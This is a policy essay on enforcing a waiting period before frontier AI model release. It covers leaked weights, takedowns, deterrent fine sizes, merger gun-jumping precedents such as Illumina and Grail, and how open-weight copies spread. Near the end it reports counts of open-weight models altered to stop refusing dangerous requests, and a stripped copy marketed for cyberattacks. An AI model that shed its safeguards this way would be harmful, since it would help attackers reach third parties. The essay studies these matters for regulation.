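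In 2013 the investment company Berkshire Hathaway failed to file before increasing its stake in Symetra, an insurer. It corrected the mistake and promised a compliance program, and the FTC sought no penalty. Within six months it made a similar mistake with shares in USG, a building materials company. Berkshire again noticed the error and filed late, but this time the FTC sought a penalty, and Berkshire paid $896,000. The FTC has also fined some companies for a first mistake, and it warns that it will pursue those with no reasonable compliance program. Even a forgiven company receives a letter stating that it broke the law, and the agencies keep the right to seek penalties later.

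The condition that the company gained nothing would be especially useful against staged leaks. A developer that used a leak as an excuse to launch early, or signed up customers because of it, would lose its relief even without proof that it had planned the leak.

Completely forgiving a first offense suits AI less well than it suits mergers. When a company files late, officials can still review the merger and challenge it, but no one can recall leaked weights, and a developer's first leak may be its worst. The rules of a hold could therefore cancel the fine only for a developer that met the security standard, reported promptly and gained nothing from the leak. A developer that reported promptly but had poor security would still owe a large part of the fine.

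### What a developer should do after a leak

After a leak of access, the developer's most urgent duty is to cut that access off. The developer can't be blamed for the hours before it knew of the leak, but even under a negligence rule, a daily fine could fairly start once it knows which account or address outsiders are using.

Prompt notice matters almost as much. The Illinois text gives a developer 15 days, half of a 30-day hold, to report unauthorized access to weights or their accidental release. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The clause covers only weights, so it would probably not have applied to the Mythos group, which used the model without obtaining its weights. California's SB 53 is narrower because it counts the theft of weights as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured.

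Merger practice suggests how to get both a fast report and a full one. The FTC tells a company that discovers a missed filing to contact it immediately. The company must also send a signed letter explaining why the violation occurred, when and how the company discovered it, any advantage it gained, and how it will prevent a repeat. FTC guidance tells the company not to delay the late filing if the letter isn't ready. After a leak, a developer could send a short notice within 24 hours saying whether the weights got out or only access to the model, then a signed letter on the same points a week or two later. Lying in the letter should carry a larger penalty than the leak.

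Takedown requests can slow the spread of copies. On March 20, 2023, an agent for Meta sent the code-sharing site GitHub a copyright complaint about a project called llama-dl. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) stated that most of the project's "forks", the copies other users had made of it, also infringed. GitHub applied the complaint to the entire network of 403 repositories, explaining that the network had more than 100 members and that the complaint covered all or most of them. This was quick, but the agent had checked only a sample, so some users may have lost non-infringing work.

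Copyright is also an uncertain basis for such requests, because it is unsettled whether the law protects weights that a training program sets and no human author writes. A hold should give officials their own power to request removal, including when a developer, like Mistral, doesn't request it. Neither kind of request works on BitTorrent, which has no host to receive it.

Developers can help websites recognize leaked files. The simplest way is to supply a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, which a site can compare with every upload. But any change to the file changes the hash. The Mistral leaker posted a "quantised" version, with the numbers rounded to make the file smaller, so a hash of the original would not have matched it. The developer could also supply unusual questions and its model's answers, which a site could use to test a suspicious upload. If it is unclear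 whether a file is real, as with numbat, the developer should have to tell officials privately, because criminals could use a public confirmation to learn which files are worth downloading.

### Whether a leak should end the hold

A leak of access doesn't affect the case for waiting, because the developer can shut the intruders out and the testers can carry on. The case is disputed when anyone can download the weights, because the hold then keeps the model only from people who obey the law. Attackers can study it, while a bank's security staff may have to wait until day 31. Strangers may also sell access to the model while its developer can't.

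If a leak ended the hold, a developer that wanted to launch early could leak its own model on day 20 and launch it on day 21, and proving that the leak was staged could take years. Even a genuine leak would benefit the developer commercially, so developers would have less reason to prevent one.

Waiting may also still be useful after a leak. The largest version of LLaMA had 65 billion parameters (the numbers in its weights). The person who posted numbat described a model with about 14 trillion, roughly 215 times as many, which needs about 85 of Amazon's AI chips just to hold it. Whether or not that file is genuine, a leading model today is far too big for a home computer. A criminal gang could rent enough chips, but most people could not, so a public launch would still give many more people access to the model. The government's tests would matter more after a leak, because officials would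 urgently need to know what attackers could now do.

On balance, after a leak, the hold should still apply to the developer's own launch, but defenders such as banks and utilities should get access at once. The developer would then gain no sales from the leak. The FTC is similarly strict in merger reviews and never ends the waiting period early for a company that files late, even if the mistake was innocent.

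If a model has spread widely and is cheap to run, officials could make an exception and end the hold at the developer's request, on condition that the developer surrender any profit it earned before the original end date. This would resemble the disgorgement in the Flakeboard case and would leave a developer little reason to stage a leak in order to sell early.

### People who copy the files

People other than the developer do much of the damage after weights escape. WizardLM 2 was online for only a few hours, but several people downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. The numbat page includes the line "Mirrors welcome", which invites others to host copies. A hold binds developers, so it would cover people who make mirrors only if the law included a separate rule for them.

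Existing law covers some of the people who spread a leaked model. A person who knowingly passes on stolen trade secrets can face a lawsuit or prosecution, but the developer would have to bring the lawsuit, and it may prefer the publicity. A rule for holds could forbid anyone who knows that a model is on hold from distributing its weights or selling access to a leaked copy. Requiring knowledge would protect students who download a file without knowing where it came from. A website could avoid liability by removing the files within a day of an official notice, and its users could appeal if it removed the wrong ones.

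In the United States, such a rule would face a free-speech challenge. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast an illegally recorded phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. A person who mirrors leaked weights might claim the same protection. The government would reply that weights are mainly a tool and that the ban lasts only until the hold ends. That argument is much stronger against someone who hosts the files than against a journalist who reports that they exist, so the rule should cover only the weights and the sale of access to them.

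## When a fine is large enough to deter

A fine deters a company when breaking the rule costs more, on average, than it brings in. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) treats enforcement as a public choice about how much to spend on police and courts, which affects an offender's chance of punishment, and how severe the punishment should be. A large fine that is unlikely to be imposed can deter as well as a small one that is almost certain.

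Let g be a developer's gain from releasing early, F the fine, and p the probability that the developer ends up paying it. The developer expects to pay p × F, so the fine deters early release if p × F is greater than g, which means F must be greater than g ÷ p. If the developer were certain to pay, any fine above the gain would be enough, but with an even chance of escaping, the fine would have to be more than twice the gain.

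Disgorgement alone therefore can't deter a developer that has any chance of not being caught. If officials catch the developer, it hands back its profit and is no worse off than if it had waited, and if they don't, it keeps the money.

### Gain or harm

Economists often base a fine on the harm an offense does, not on the offender's gain. In an example from Polinsky and Shavell, the government has a 50% chance of catching a factory whose pollution would do $10,000 of harm, and imposing a fine costs the government $3,000. The right fine is $23,000, twice the harm plus the cost of imposing the fine. It deters only factories that would gain less from polluting than the expected fine.

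That result makes sense for pollution, because some polluting factories produce more value than they destroy, but it fits a hold less well. Suppose an early release would bring a developer $200 million and do $40 million of harm on average. With a 90% chance of punishment, the harm-based fine would be about $44 million, and the developer would release the model and pay. If legislators want every developer to wait, the fine has to exceed the gain divided by the probability of punishment, however small the harm.

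The harm-based fine is sometimes larger. A 1% chance of $50 billion in damage is an expected harm of $500 million, so the fine would be about $556 million at the same p.

Polinsky and Shavell's 1994 article *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim or the Gain to the Injurer?* gives a reason to base fines on harm rather than gain. If a fine is based on gain and officials underestimate that gain even slightly, the company will go ahead, even if the harm is enormous. This is a real risk with AI, because the developer knows its own sales forecasts and officials don't. But nobody can reliably estimate the harm from 20 extra days of access to a new model either. Officials who have to guess the gain should set the fine well above their guess.

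### An illustrative example

In this invented example, a developer with annual sales of $20 billion offers a hosted model to the public on day 11 of a 30-day hold, with 20 days left counting that day. The developer gains $200 million from going early, and the chance that it pays the fine is 0.9. To offset that gain on average, the fine must be $200 million ÷ 0.9, or about $222 million, which is about $11.1 million for each of the 20 days.

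The table compares that sum with the amounts that existing laws and bills would allow.

| Fine | Total for 20 days | Average cost to the developer at p = 0.9 | Chance of punishment needed to deter a $200 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger rate, $53,088 a day | $1.06 million | $0.96 million | Not possible |
| $1 million a day | $20 million | $18 million | Not possible |
| $11.1 million a day | $222 million | $200 million | 90% |
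| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $540 million | 33% |
| 10% of turnover | $2 billion | $1.8 billion | 10% |

A fine at the merger rate would be less than a hundredth of the amount needed to deter early release. Even the $1 million a day proposed in bills before Congress would recover only a tenth of the developer's gain. A developer facing either fine would treat it as a modest launch expense.

Both turnover-based fines are large enough to deter, even at some discount. The 3% fine deters as long as the developer pays more than about 37% of the maximum, and the 10% fine as long as it pays more than about 11%. XCL and its partners paid 65% of their maximum, but Edwards and Genesis together paid only 16%. At 16%, the 3% fine falls from $600 million to $96 million, which is too little to deter, while the 10% fine falls to $320 million, which is still enough. A legislature that expects prosecutors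 to settle at such discounts must either set the maximum well above the fine needed to deter or limit the discounts.

The fine needed is also sensitive to both guesses. This table gives it for other values, along with the amount per day over 20 days.

| Gain | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $56 million ($2.8 million a day) | $100 million ($5 million) | $500 million ($25 million) |
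| $200 million | $222 million ($11.1 million) | $400 million ($20 million) | $2 billion ($100 million) |
| $1 billion | $1.11 billion ($55.6 million) | $2 billion ($100 million) | $10 billion ($500 million) |

### What a head start is worth

A gain of $200 million looks plausible given the revenue of the largest developers. Anthropic's run-rate revenue (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $81 billion on October 31, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). That is about $222 million a day, which happens to equal the fine in the example.

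Run-rate figures can overstate a company's annual revenue when it has just had a good month. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, calls the latest rise a startling one-month surge and notes a warning in the filing that growth may slow sharply. Revenue for the whole third quarter was $16.8 billion (Dina 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*), or about $183 million a day.

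Nearly all of this money would have come in without an early release, because customers were already paying for older models. Only the extra revenue, minus the extra costs, counts toward g. Anthropic told investors that it was profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter, but *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports growing losses. A gain of $200 million over 20 days is $10 million a day, or about 4.5% of Anthropic's run rate. Some of the $200 million would have come in after day 30 anyway.

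Competition could make the gain large. A business that builds its software around one developer's model has to rewrite and retest that software to switch, so a customer won in those 20 days may stay for a year or more. If a head start let the $20 billion developer take customers worth 1% of its annual sales from a rival, it would collect $200 million over the next year, before costs. For a company with Anthropic's run rate, 1% would be $810 million.

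Large fixed costs add to the pressure to release early. Anthropic has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity and related infrastructure, and expects to incur about half of that by the end of 2030. A developer that must pay for computers whether or not customers use them keeps more of each extra dollar of revenue.

A head start is worth most when two developers have similar models ready at the same time. If both are under a hold and only one obeys, the other has the market for new models to itself. That developer might gain almost nothing by releasing early if its rival were months behind. A fixed daily fine doesn't change with the value of the head start.

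A turnover-based fine scales with a company's size, but it can lag behind fast growth. The EU's AI Act uses turnover from the preceding financial year. If a developer's sales quadruple in a year, its maximum fine is based on a quarter of its current sales, while its gain from releasing early depends on its current size.

### The chance of being caught, and the delay before paying

Officials can hardly miss a public launch, because the developer announces it and anyone can check the date. The remaining doubt is whether the government will sue and win, so a p of 0.9 is reasonable if the law is clear and prosecutors are willing.

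Private access is much harder to detect. Suppose the developer instead gives 20 large customers private logins on day 11 and earns $40 million from them, a fifth of the gain from the public launch. If officials have only a 10% chance of proving the violation, the fine needed to deter it is $400 million, nearly double the fine for the public launch. Discovery can also depend on luck, as the Altice and Edwards cases suggest.

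Becker's analysis suggests keeping detection low and raising the fine, since inspectors cost money and a larger fine costs almost nothing. This doesn't work when the necessary fine is more than a company can pay or a court will impose. Better detection may then be cheaper. If access records and tips from employees raised the chance of proving the quiet release from 10% to 50%, a fine of $80 million would be enough.

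Delay weakens a fine further. XCL and its partners paid more than three years after their violation ended. If a developer can earn 10% a year on its money, a $222 million fine due in three years costs it only $167 million in today's terms. Interest at 5.5% a year would raise that to $196 million, still short of the target. A hold law could charge interest from the day of the early release, at a rate no lower than the developer's cost of capital. It could also require a deposit while the developer appeals.

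### Illumina and Grail

The gene-sequencing company Illumina appears to have made the calculation openly. In September 2020 it agreed to buy back Grail, a company it had founded and spun off. Grail was developing a blood test to find many kinds of cancer early. The FTC's *In the Matter of Illumina, Inc., a corporation and GRAIL, Inc* puts the price at $7.1 billion.

Grail had no sales anywhere, so the deal fell below the European filing thresholds. The European Commission nevertheless invited national authorities to refer it, and on April 19, 2021, accepted a request from France, which five other countries had joined. Illumina then had to wait for clearance. It sued nine days later, arguing that the Commission had no jurisdiction.

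The US FTC had asked a court to stop the deal from closing. In May it dropped that request, which left it without a hold of its own, because the European duty to wait already barred the companies from closing and the FTC assumed they would obey.

Illumina was running short of time. Its contract with Grail set a closing date of September 20, extendable to December 20, and the Commission's in-depth review had only begun in July. If the deal failed, Illumina risked a $300 million break-up fee, according to JD Supra. Pavers and Road Builders Benefit Funds' *Verified Amended Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2025), a shareholder lawsuit against Illumina's directors, quotes minutes of board meetings that August. The chief executive, Francis deSouza, recommended closing without approval because waiting "would risk termination of the transaction". The board also decided to double the insurance protecting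 directors and officers from personal liability, to $300 million.

Illumina closed the deal on August 18, 2021. It told investors the same day that the Commission would probably seek a fine of up to 10% of its turnover, so it knew the maximum fine when it closed. Illumina denies the shareholders' claims, and their law firm, Cohen Milstein, still lists the case as current.

In July 2023 the Commission fined Illumina about €432 million ($479 million), the full 10% of its revenue. Grail paid a symbolic €1,000. *European Commission Levies Record Fines on Illumina, GRAIL Merger* (Proffitt, 2023) quotes the Commission's finding that Illumina "strategically weighed up the risk of a gun-jumping fine" against the break-up fee. The Commission also found that Illumina had considered the profits it could make by closing early, even if it later had to sell Grail. The previous record fine, against Altice,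 was roughly 1% of that company's revenue, according to Law360's *EU Illumina Grail Fine Cools Cos.' Merger Control Approach*.

Illumina called the fine unlawful and disproportionate. It said the deal would have expired before the Commission could decide, and that it had voluntarily run the two companies separately. The Commission accepted the separation as a mitigating factor.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled for Illumina on September 3, 2024, holding that the Commission could not take referrals from countries that had their own merger laws but no power under them to review the deal. *Illumina-Grail merger* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2024) explains that companies must be able to determine easily whether they have to submit a deal for review. Three days after the ruling, the Commission withdrew the fine, along with its orders blocking and unwinding the merger (European Commission,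 *Commission decision withdrawing decisions in cases M.10188*, 2024).

Illumina never paid the fine in cash and instead gave guarantees while it appealed. When the Commission withdrew the fine, which had been accruing interest at 5.5% a year, Illumina recorded a net gain of $481 million.

A $479 million fine is larger than the $300 million fee Illumina was trying to avoid, but whether it deters also depends on the chance of having to pay it. On those two sums alone, closing was cheaper if Illumina thought the fine had less than a 63% chance of surviving. Any profit it expected from owning Grail made closing attractive even if that chance was higher. Illumina was already challenging the Commission's jurisdiction, and the challenge succeeded.

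Illumina still lost heavily by closing early, for reasons other than the fine. According to the shareholders' complaint, which cites Grail's own disclosures, Illumina supplied Grail with $3.09 billion in cash after the closing, more than six times the fine. Illumina spun Grail off again in June 2024, a few months before it won in court. A company that expects its purchase to succeed won't count such losses in advance, so they add little to deterrence.

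The case shows the risk of basing an AI hold on a secret or disputed threshold. If a developer can plausibly argue that its model was never covered, p is lower, even if everyone saw the launch. If that doubt cut p from 0.9 to 0.45, the fine in the example would have to double to $444 million. Publishing a clear test for which models are covered would restore the deterrent without raising the fine.

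### Whether penalties change what companies do

Evidence from other kinds of regulation suggests that penalties change corporate conduct, though much depends on how they are enforced. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. One additional fine reduced the rate of violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, apparently because the fine convinced them that the regulator was serious. Warnings and other non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

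Making fines larger seems to help less than making them credible. Stafford (2002) found that violations of hazardous waste rules fell after the US Environmental Protection Agency sharply raised its penalties in 1991, but by much less than the penalties had grown. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey et al., 2016) pooled studies of corporate crime and concluded that a mix of measures, such as inspections together with sanctions, was likely to work better than any single one.

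A fine that is too small may even increase violations. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini reported an experiment at ten Israeli day-care centers. Six of them began charging parents a small fine for collecting children late, and late pickups roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of extra care. Companies may respond differently from parents, but a developer that now waits out of a sense of obligation might stop waiting if the law set the price of an early launch at $53,088 a day.

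There is little evidence on whether gun-jumping fines deter violations. The sharp rise in the American daily maximum in 2016 is a poor natural experiment because the agencies bring only a few penalty cases a year and nobody can count the violations they miss. A change in the number of cases could mean that companies were complying more or that they were hiding violations better.

JD Supra describes Illumina as the only company to have intentionally closed a deal during a European review. Almost every company that files evidently obeys the duty to wait, but the fine may not be the main reason. A company that closes early also risks being ordered to sell the acquired business, which is expensive and disruptive. A developer that publishes its model's weights faces no equivalent risk, because an order can't undo the release.

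There is better evidence on how companies respond to the duty to notify. In 2001 Congress raised the value at which an American merger requires a filing. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) compared newly exempt mergers with those that still had to file. Investigations of the exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and more of these mergers were between competitors. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart 2023) found about 40% more deals than expected just below the filing threshold. Under a hold, developers could similarly keep test scores just below a threshold.

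### Reputation and government business

A company may fear bad publicity more than the fine. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, examined 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. The damage to their reputations, measured by lost market value, was more than 7.5 times all the legal penalties combined. If the same were true of early releases, even a $20 million fine might deter a company.

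Reputational damage probably won't make up for a fine that is too small to deter an early release. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Mayer and Polo studied penalties on British financial companies. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines when the misconduct hurt customers or investors, but there was no such loss when it hurt third parties. With an early release, customers get a product they want sooner and investors make money. Those it endangers, such as a hospital whose systems an attacker breaks into, may be third parties who have no dealings with the developer.

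Illumina's share price shows how hard such losses are to measure. According to the shareholders' complaint, the price had fallen more than 80% by the time Illumina spun off Grail. But *Illumina, Grail Beat Investor Suit Over Doomed Acquisition* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed a separate investor lawsuit in September 2025 because the investors had not tied the drops in the share price closely enough to revelations of the alleged fraud. Disappointing results and a fight with regulators can also lower a share price.

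Publicizing a fine may influence other companies more than the fine itself. In 2009 the American workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cutoff. Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared areas around employers whose penalties were just above and just below the cutoff. After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry had 73% fewer violations, an improvement that would otherwise have taken 210 extra inspections. An AI regulator could publicize each early release and its fine at almost no cost.

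Losing government contracts could hurt a developer more than damage to its reputation. Federal agencies can bar a contractor they consider irresponsible from new contracts, usually for up to three years. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, the same amount as the gain in the example. But a developer would lose only the profit on such a contract, and $200 million is a small part of sales for a company that earns that much in a day. The threat is also less believable when the government depends on the developer's models.

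### Companies that cannot pay

All these calculations assume the developer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed people and companies whose assets are smaller than the harm they might cause. Because they can't lose more than they have, the law gives them too little reason to be careful.

Suppose a start-up has $30 million in the bank and spends its revenue on computing as fast as it comes in. Releasing early would bring its owners $50 million, perhaps because they could sell shares at a higher price. The fine for early release is $222 million, but the company can pay only $30 million. If p is 0.9, its average loss is $27 million, which is less than the $50 million gain, so it releases the model and would do the same if the fine were $2 billion.

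Large companies can have the same problem when the harm is great enough. A model that helped attackers shut down a national payment system could do more damage than even a very rich developer could pay for. A company can also put a risky project into a subsidiary with few assets, so a hold law should make the parent liable for the subsidiary's fine.

One remedy is to require developers to secure enough money in advance to pay the fine. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that such rules can lead companies to take fewer risks and more care. Insurance works well when the insurer can observe how careful its customer is, but otherwise it weakens the customer's incentive to take care. An insurer could easily see whether a developer had released a model early, but a policy that covered a deliberate violation would defeat the purpose of the fine.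 A deposit would be safer. The developer would pay it when it notified the government, and get it back when the hold ended.

### The case against very large fines

Shavell also points out that asset requirements can keep companies with little money out of an activity, even when it would be better for them to take part. A $222 million deposit would inconvenience Google but put most start-ups out of business, which would protect the largest developers from new competitors. Scaling the deposit to the company's size would avoid this but bring back the problem of companies that can't pay. The compromise may have to be a substantial deposit for only the most dangerous models.

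Very large fines could also discourage developers from notifying officials. A developer that files a notice tells officials which model to watch and when the hold ends, so they can easily detect a breach. A developer that doesn't file can hope that nobody realizes its model was covered. Suppose the fine is $222 million for either offense, and officials have a 90% chance of proving a breach after notice but only a 50% chance of proving a failure to notify. On average, breaking the hold after notice would then cost about $200 million, and failing to notify would cost $111 million. To make failing to notify at least as costly, the fine for it would have to be about $400 million.

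Large fines would also affect innocent companies. Suppose a developer plans a legitimate safety preview worth $10 million to it, but sees a 2% chance that a court would mistake the preview for an early release. With a $2 billion fine, the expected penalty is $40 million, which is more than the preview is worth, so the developer cancels it. A clear rule and a way to get an official answer beforehand would reduce the problem.

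American courts might also refuse to impose the largest fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Supreme Court would not let the government keep all of the $357,144 that a traveler had failed to declare, because forfeiting the full amount would have been grossly disproportional to a reporting offense. The Court has not decided whether the constitutional limit on excessive fines also protects corporations. A government defending a huge fine for releasing a harmless model ten days early would have to explain why those ten days mattered.

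Tying the fine to the gain would answer some of these objections. American securities law already allows a penalty of up to three times the profit from insider trading. A fine of three times the gain deters whenever p is above one-third, and it would be small for a developer that gained little. Officials would still have to estimate the gain from the developer's records. The law could set a minimum fine, as a percentage of turnover, for cases where they couldn't.

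## Why an open-weight release weakens a daily fine

A fine for breaking a hold is meant to deter the developer from releasing a model early and, if the developer does so anyway, to push it to withdraw the model. A daily fine suits the second purpose because the developer pays less if it withdraws the model sooner.

Suppose a developer earns $10 million for each day it offers a hosted model early. If the fine is $15 million a day and the chance of paying it is 90%, the developer pays $13.5 million a day on average and so loses $3.5 million. It therefore has a good reason to switch the model off, which ends all use outside the company. An open-weight developer may avoid the next day's fine by taking down its download page, but every existing copy stays in use.

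Britain's AI Security Institute says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the weights are out, the developer's means of stopping misuse are "lost permanently".

### What is left of deterrence

A fine can still deter developers from releasing weights early. The law punishes arson and the betrayal of military secrets, although no penalty can rebuild a house or restore secrecy. Those penalties deter people who haven't yet acted. A developer deciding on day 11 of a hold whether to publish its weights can likewise compare the fine with the gain, and the fine should stop it if it is larger than the gain divided by the chance of having to pay.

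The daily fine also pushes a developer to correct an unintentional violation, but this only helps if the model is hosted. A company may misread the threshold for covered models, or publish by accident, as Microsoft did with WizardLM 2. A notice from officials and a fine that grows each day can get the company to take a hosted model down within hours. An open-weight release can't be undone, and the fine does little to deter it beforehand if the company doesn't know it is breaking the rule.

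A fine won't deter a developer that stands to gain more from an early release than the largest fine it could face. Companies that give weights away may be in this position because they can earn little from sales and still be very valuable. The Chinese developer Z.ai published GLM-5.2, then probably the most capable open-weight model, in June 2026. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the American government testing center CAISI, reports that Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion. A fine of 10% of turnover would be $10.5 million. If an early release raised the company's value by just 1%, its shareholders would gain $650 million. A turnover-based fine, which worked best in the example of a large hosted developer, would therefore do almost nothing to deter Z.ai.

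A fine also fails to deter a company whose assets are smaller than the penalty or the harm, or anyone the government can't identify or collect from. Because no one can recall weights once they are released, the fine should exceed the expected gain by more for an open-weight release than for a hosted one.

The breach isn't to blame for all the later damage, though, because the developer could lawfully have published the same weights on day 31, and they would have been just as hard to recall. A release on day 11 deprives the public of 20 days of preparation and of the chance that the remaining tests would have revealed a reason to keep the weights private. Testers can continue after an early hosted release, and the developer can act on what they find, but a discovery on day 25 comes too late if the weights are already public. If there was a 1% chance of a discovery that would have prevented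 $20 billion of damage, losing that chance caused an expected loss of $200 million.

### The bakery case

American courts have considered when a breach counts as continuing from day to day. In 1962 Continental Baking agreed to an FTC order that barred it from "acquiring" other bakeries for ten years without permission. The government later sued it over three purchases and asked for $1,000 a day for each, from the date of the contract to the date of the lawsuit. The trial judge found two violations and imposed a single $5,000 penalty for each, reasoning that a violation was complete once the company had bought the bakery.

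In *United States v. ITT Continental Baking Co* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the government by five votes to four. The majority held that "acquiring" a bakery includes keeping it, so the violation continued until the company sold what it had bought. Otherwise the penalty would have been a minor tax on a profitable purchase. The dissenters thought that the order barred only buying and that the majority had added a ban on holding.

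The majority also explained what daily penalties are for. Examples in the legislative history included a price-fixing conspiracy, a merger that a company refuses to dissolve and a billboard that stays up despite an order against false advertising. In each case, the harm to the public and the advantage to the violator grow with time, and the violator could end the effects if it wanted to. When a violation lacks these features, the Court said, daily penalties would probably deter no better than a single penalty, and letting them accumulate would be "unfair".

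An early hosted release has both features. An early open-weight release may have the first, since more people can misuse the model each week and the developer may keep gaining users, but it lacks the second because the developer can't retrieve the copies. A developer fined daily for copies on other people's computers would quote that passage in court.

The decision interpreted a consent order and two statutes about disobeying the FTC, so it wouldn't control a new AI law. Congress could define an open-weight violation however it liked, within constitutional limits. But if it copied a phrase such as "each day of violation", courts would probably look to the decision's reasoning. Drafters could avoid the dispute that split the Court by banning both the release and any later offer of the weights during the hold.

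Counting more days raises only the maximum penalty, and a trial judge still decides the amount. The trial judge in this case remarked that it would be unreasonable for the FTC to knowingly let daily penalties build up without warning the company. The Supreme Court left that question open, so an AI regulator that saw weights appear during a hold should send a notice the same day.

### When the count of days ends

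The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate sets a daily fine but no rule for when a violation ends. It defines deploying as "an action taken" by the developer and lists an open-source release as an example, which suggests that a release completed in an afternoon is a one-day violation. But the definition also covers providing access, so the violation could last as long as the developer's download page works. A developer that had never joined the testing program would also be breaching a separate duty until it joined, regardless of how far the weights had spread.

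The table compares four points at which a daily fine could stop after a developer breaks a 30-day hold on day 11, with 20 days left, including that day. It uses three daily rates: the merger rate, the rate in the bills before Congress, and the $11.1 million that would offset a $200 million gain if the chance of paying the fine is 90%. The second row assumes that the developer removes its files the next day, and the last row assumes that the fine runs until a judgment three years later.

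| When the violation ends | Days | At $53,088 a day | At $1 million a day | At $11.1 million a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At upload | 1 | $53,088 | $1 million | $11.1 million |
| When the developer removes its own copy | 2 | $106,176 | $2 million | $22.2 million |
| When the hold would have expired | 20 | $1.06 million | $20 million | $222 million |
| Never | 1,095 | $58.1 million | $1.1 billion | $12.2 billion |

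If the violation ends when the weights are uploaded, the developer pays the daily fine only once. A senator who supported daily penalties in 1950 warned that a single $5,000 fine would be a cheap license to mislead customers, and many AI developers could easily afford a single $1 million fine. The developer would also pay the same amount for releasing on day 2 of the hold as on day 29, although the public loses far more preparation time with a release on day 2.

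Ending the count when the developer removes its own copy fits the billboard example best, because the developer chooses each day whether to keep offering the files. Quick removal does some good, since casual users may not look for a copy elsewhere. But a developer that planned the breach could post the weights on day 11, wait for others to copy them, and remove the page on day 12. At $11.1 million a day, it would pay $22.2 million, a tenth of the sum needed to deter it.

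Counting to the end of the hold would be the best of the four options. The fine would match the developer's head start, and the developer could calculate it before publishing. But it would give the developer no reason to remove the files, so the law would need a second daily fine for leaving them up after an official notice. A daily fine would suit that conduct because the developer can remove the page.

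This count conflicts with stopping the hold's clock while a model is unlawfully available, a measure that works well for hosted models. Copies of published weights may remain available permanently, in which case the hold would never expire. A law that used both rules would have to stop the clock only while the developer itself offers the model.

A daily fine with no end date produces a frightening total but adds little pressure, because once the weights are out, the developer owes the same amount whatever it does next. The total depends mostly on how long the government takes to bring its case, and a small company would be bankrupt long before the judgment.

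### The constitutional limit on endless fines

The Eighth Amendment forbids excessive fines. In *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court applied this clause to civil payments that serve partly as punishment, as a daily fine for breaking a hold clearly would. Courts would then use the *Bajakajian* test to decide whether the fine was grossly disproportionate to the offense. A drafter would be unwise to assume that the clause does not protect corporations.

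Judges often accept large totals when a legislature has set the rate and the defendant has repeated the offense. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), a federal appeals court upheld a judgment of about $1.18 million against a medical practice whose 214 false claims had cost the government a total of $755. Each claim carried its own minimum penalty.

Daily fines for a lasting condition are easier to contest, particularly when someone else created the condition. In *Thomas v. County of Humboldt* (2024), another appeals court revived a challenge by California landowners to fines of thousands of dollars a day for alleged cannabis-related violations, some of which they blamed on previous owners. An open-weight developer did create the condition, but by the second year it would be paying fines for copies that other people keep and that it can't delete.

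On these precedents, a total fine of $222 million looks defensible for a deliberate release that earned $200 million, but $12.2 billion does not, because more than 98% of it would come from days after the hold would have expired. A law could reduce the risk by stopping the daily fine on day 30 and capping the total at a multiple of the developer's gain.

### How widely copies spread

The case against a daily fine assumes that copies survive after the developer stops distributing the model. The most detailed evidence comes from models that users have altered to stop refusing dangerous requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Other users had repackaged them 8,164 times, or 2.4 times each on average, usually by compressing them to run on ordinary computers. Other people made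 about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models.

Removing the original leaves those copies in place, often on other accounts and sites. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 producers and 1,011 redistributors, with little overlap and no sign of explicit coordination between the groups. Enforcement can still have some effect, because three accounts made 52% of the copies and one of them has since disappeared from Hugging Face. But fining the original developer gives the producers and redistributors no reason to stop.

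Counts of altered models vary with what researchers include. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598, downloaded an average of 15,461 times each. For open models in general, *The ATOM Report* (2026) recorded over 3 billion downloads of about 1,500 models between November 2023 and March 2026, an average of about 2 million each. Most of those downloads were presumably harmless, but any of them could leave a copy that outlasts the original.

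These studies cover periods of months, but a hold depends on what happens within hours or days. The evidence on speed is thinner and comes from single cases, such as the reposting of WizardLM 2. A more recent case involves a much stronger model, GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published on August 28, 2026. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that by early October, Hugging Face had removed a version that an uploader had stripped of safeguards and marketed for cyberattacks. Someone had therefore altered and reposted one of the strongest open models within about six weeks, and other altered versions stayed up.

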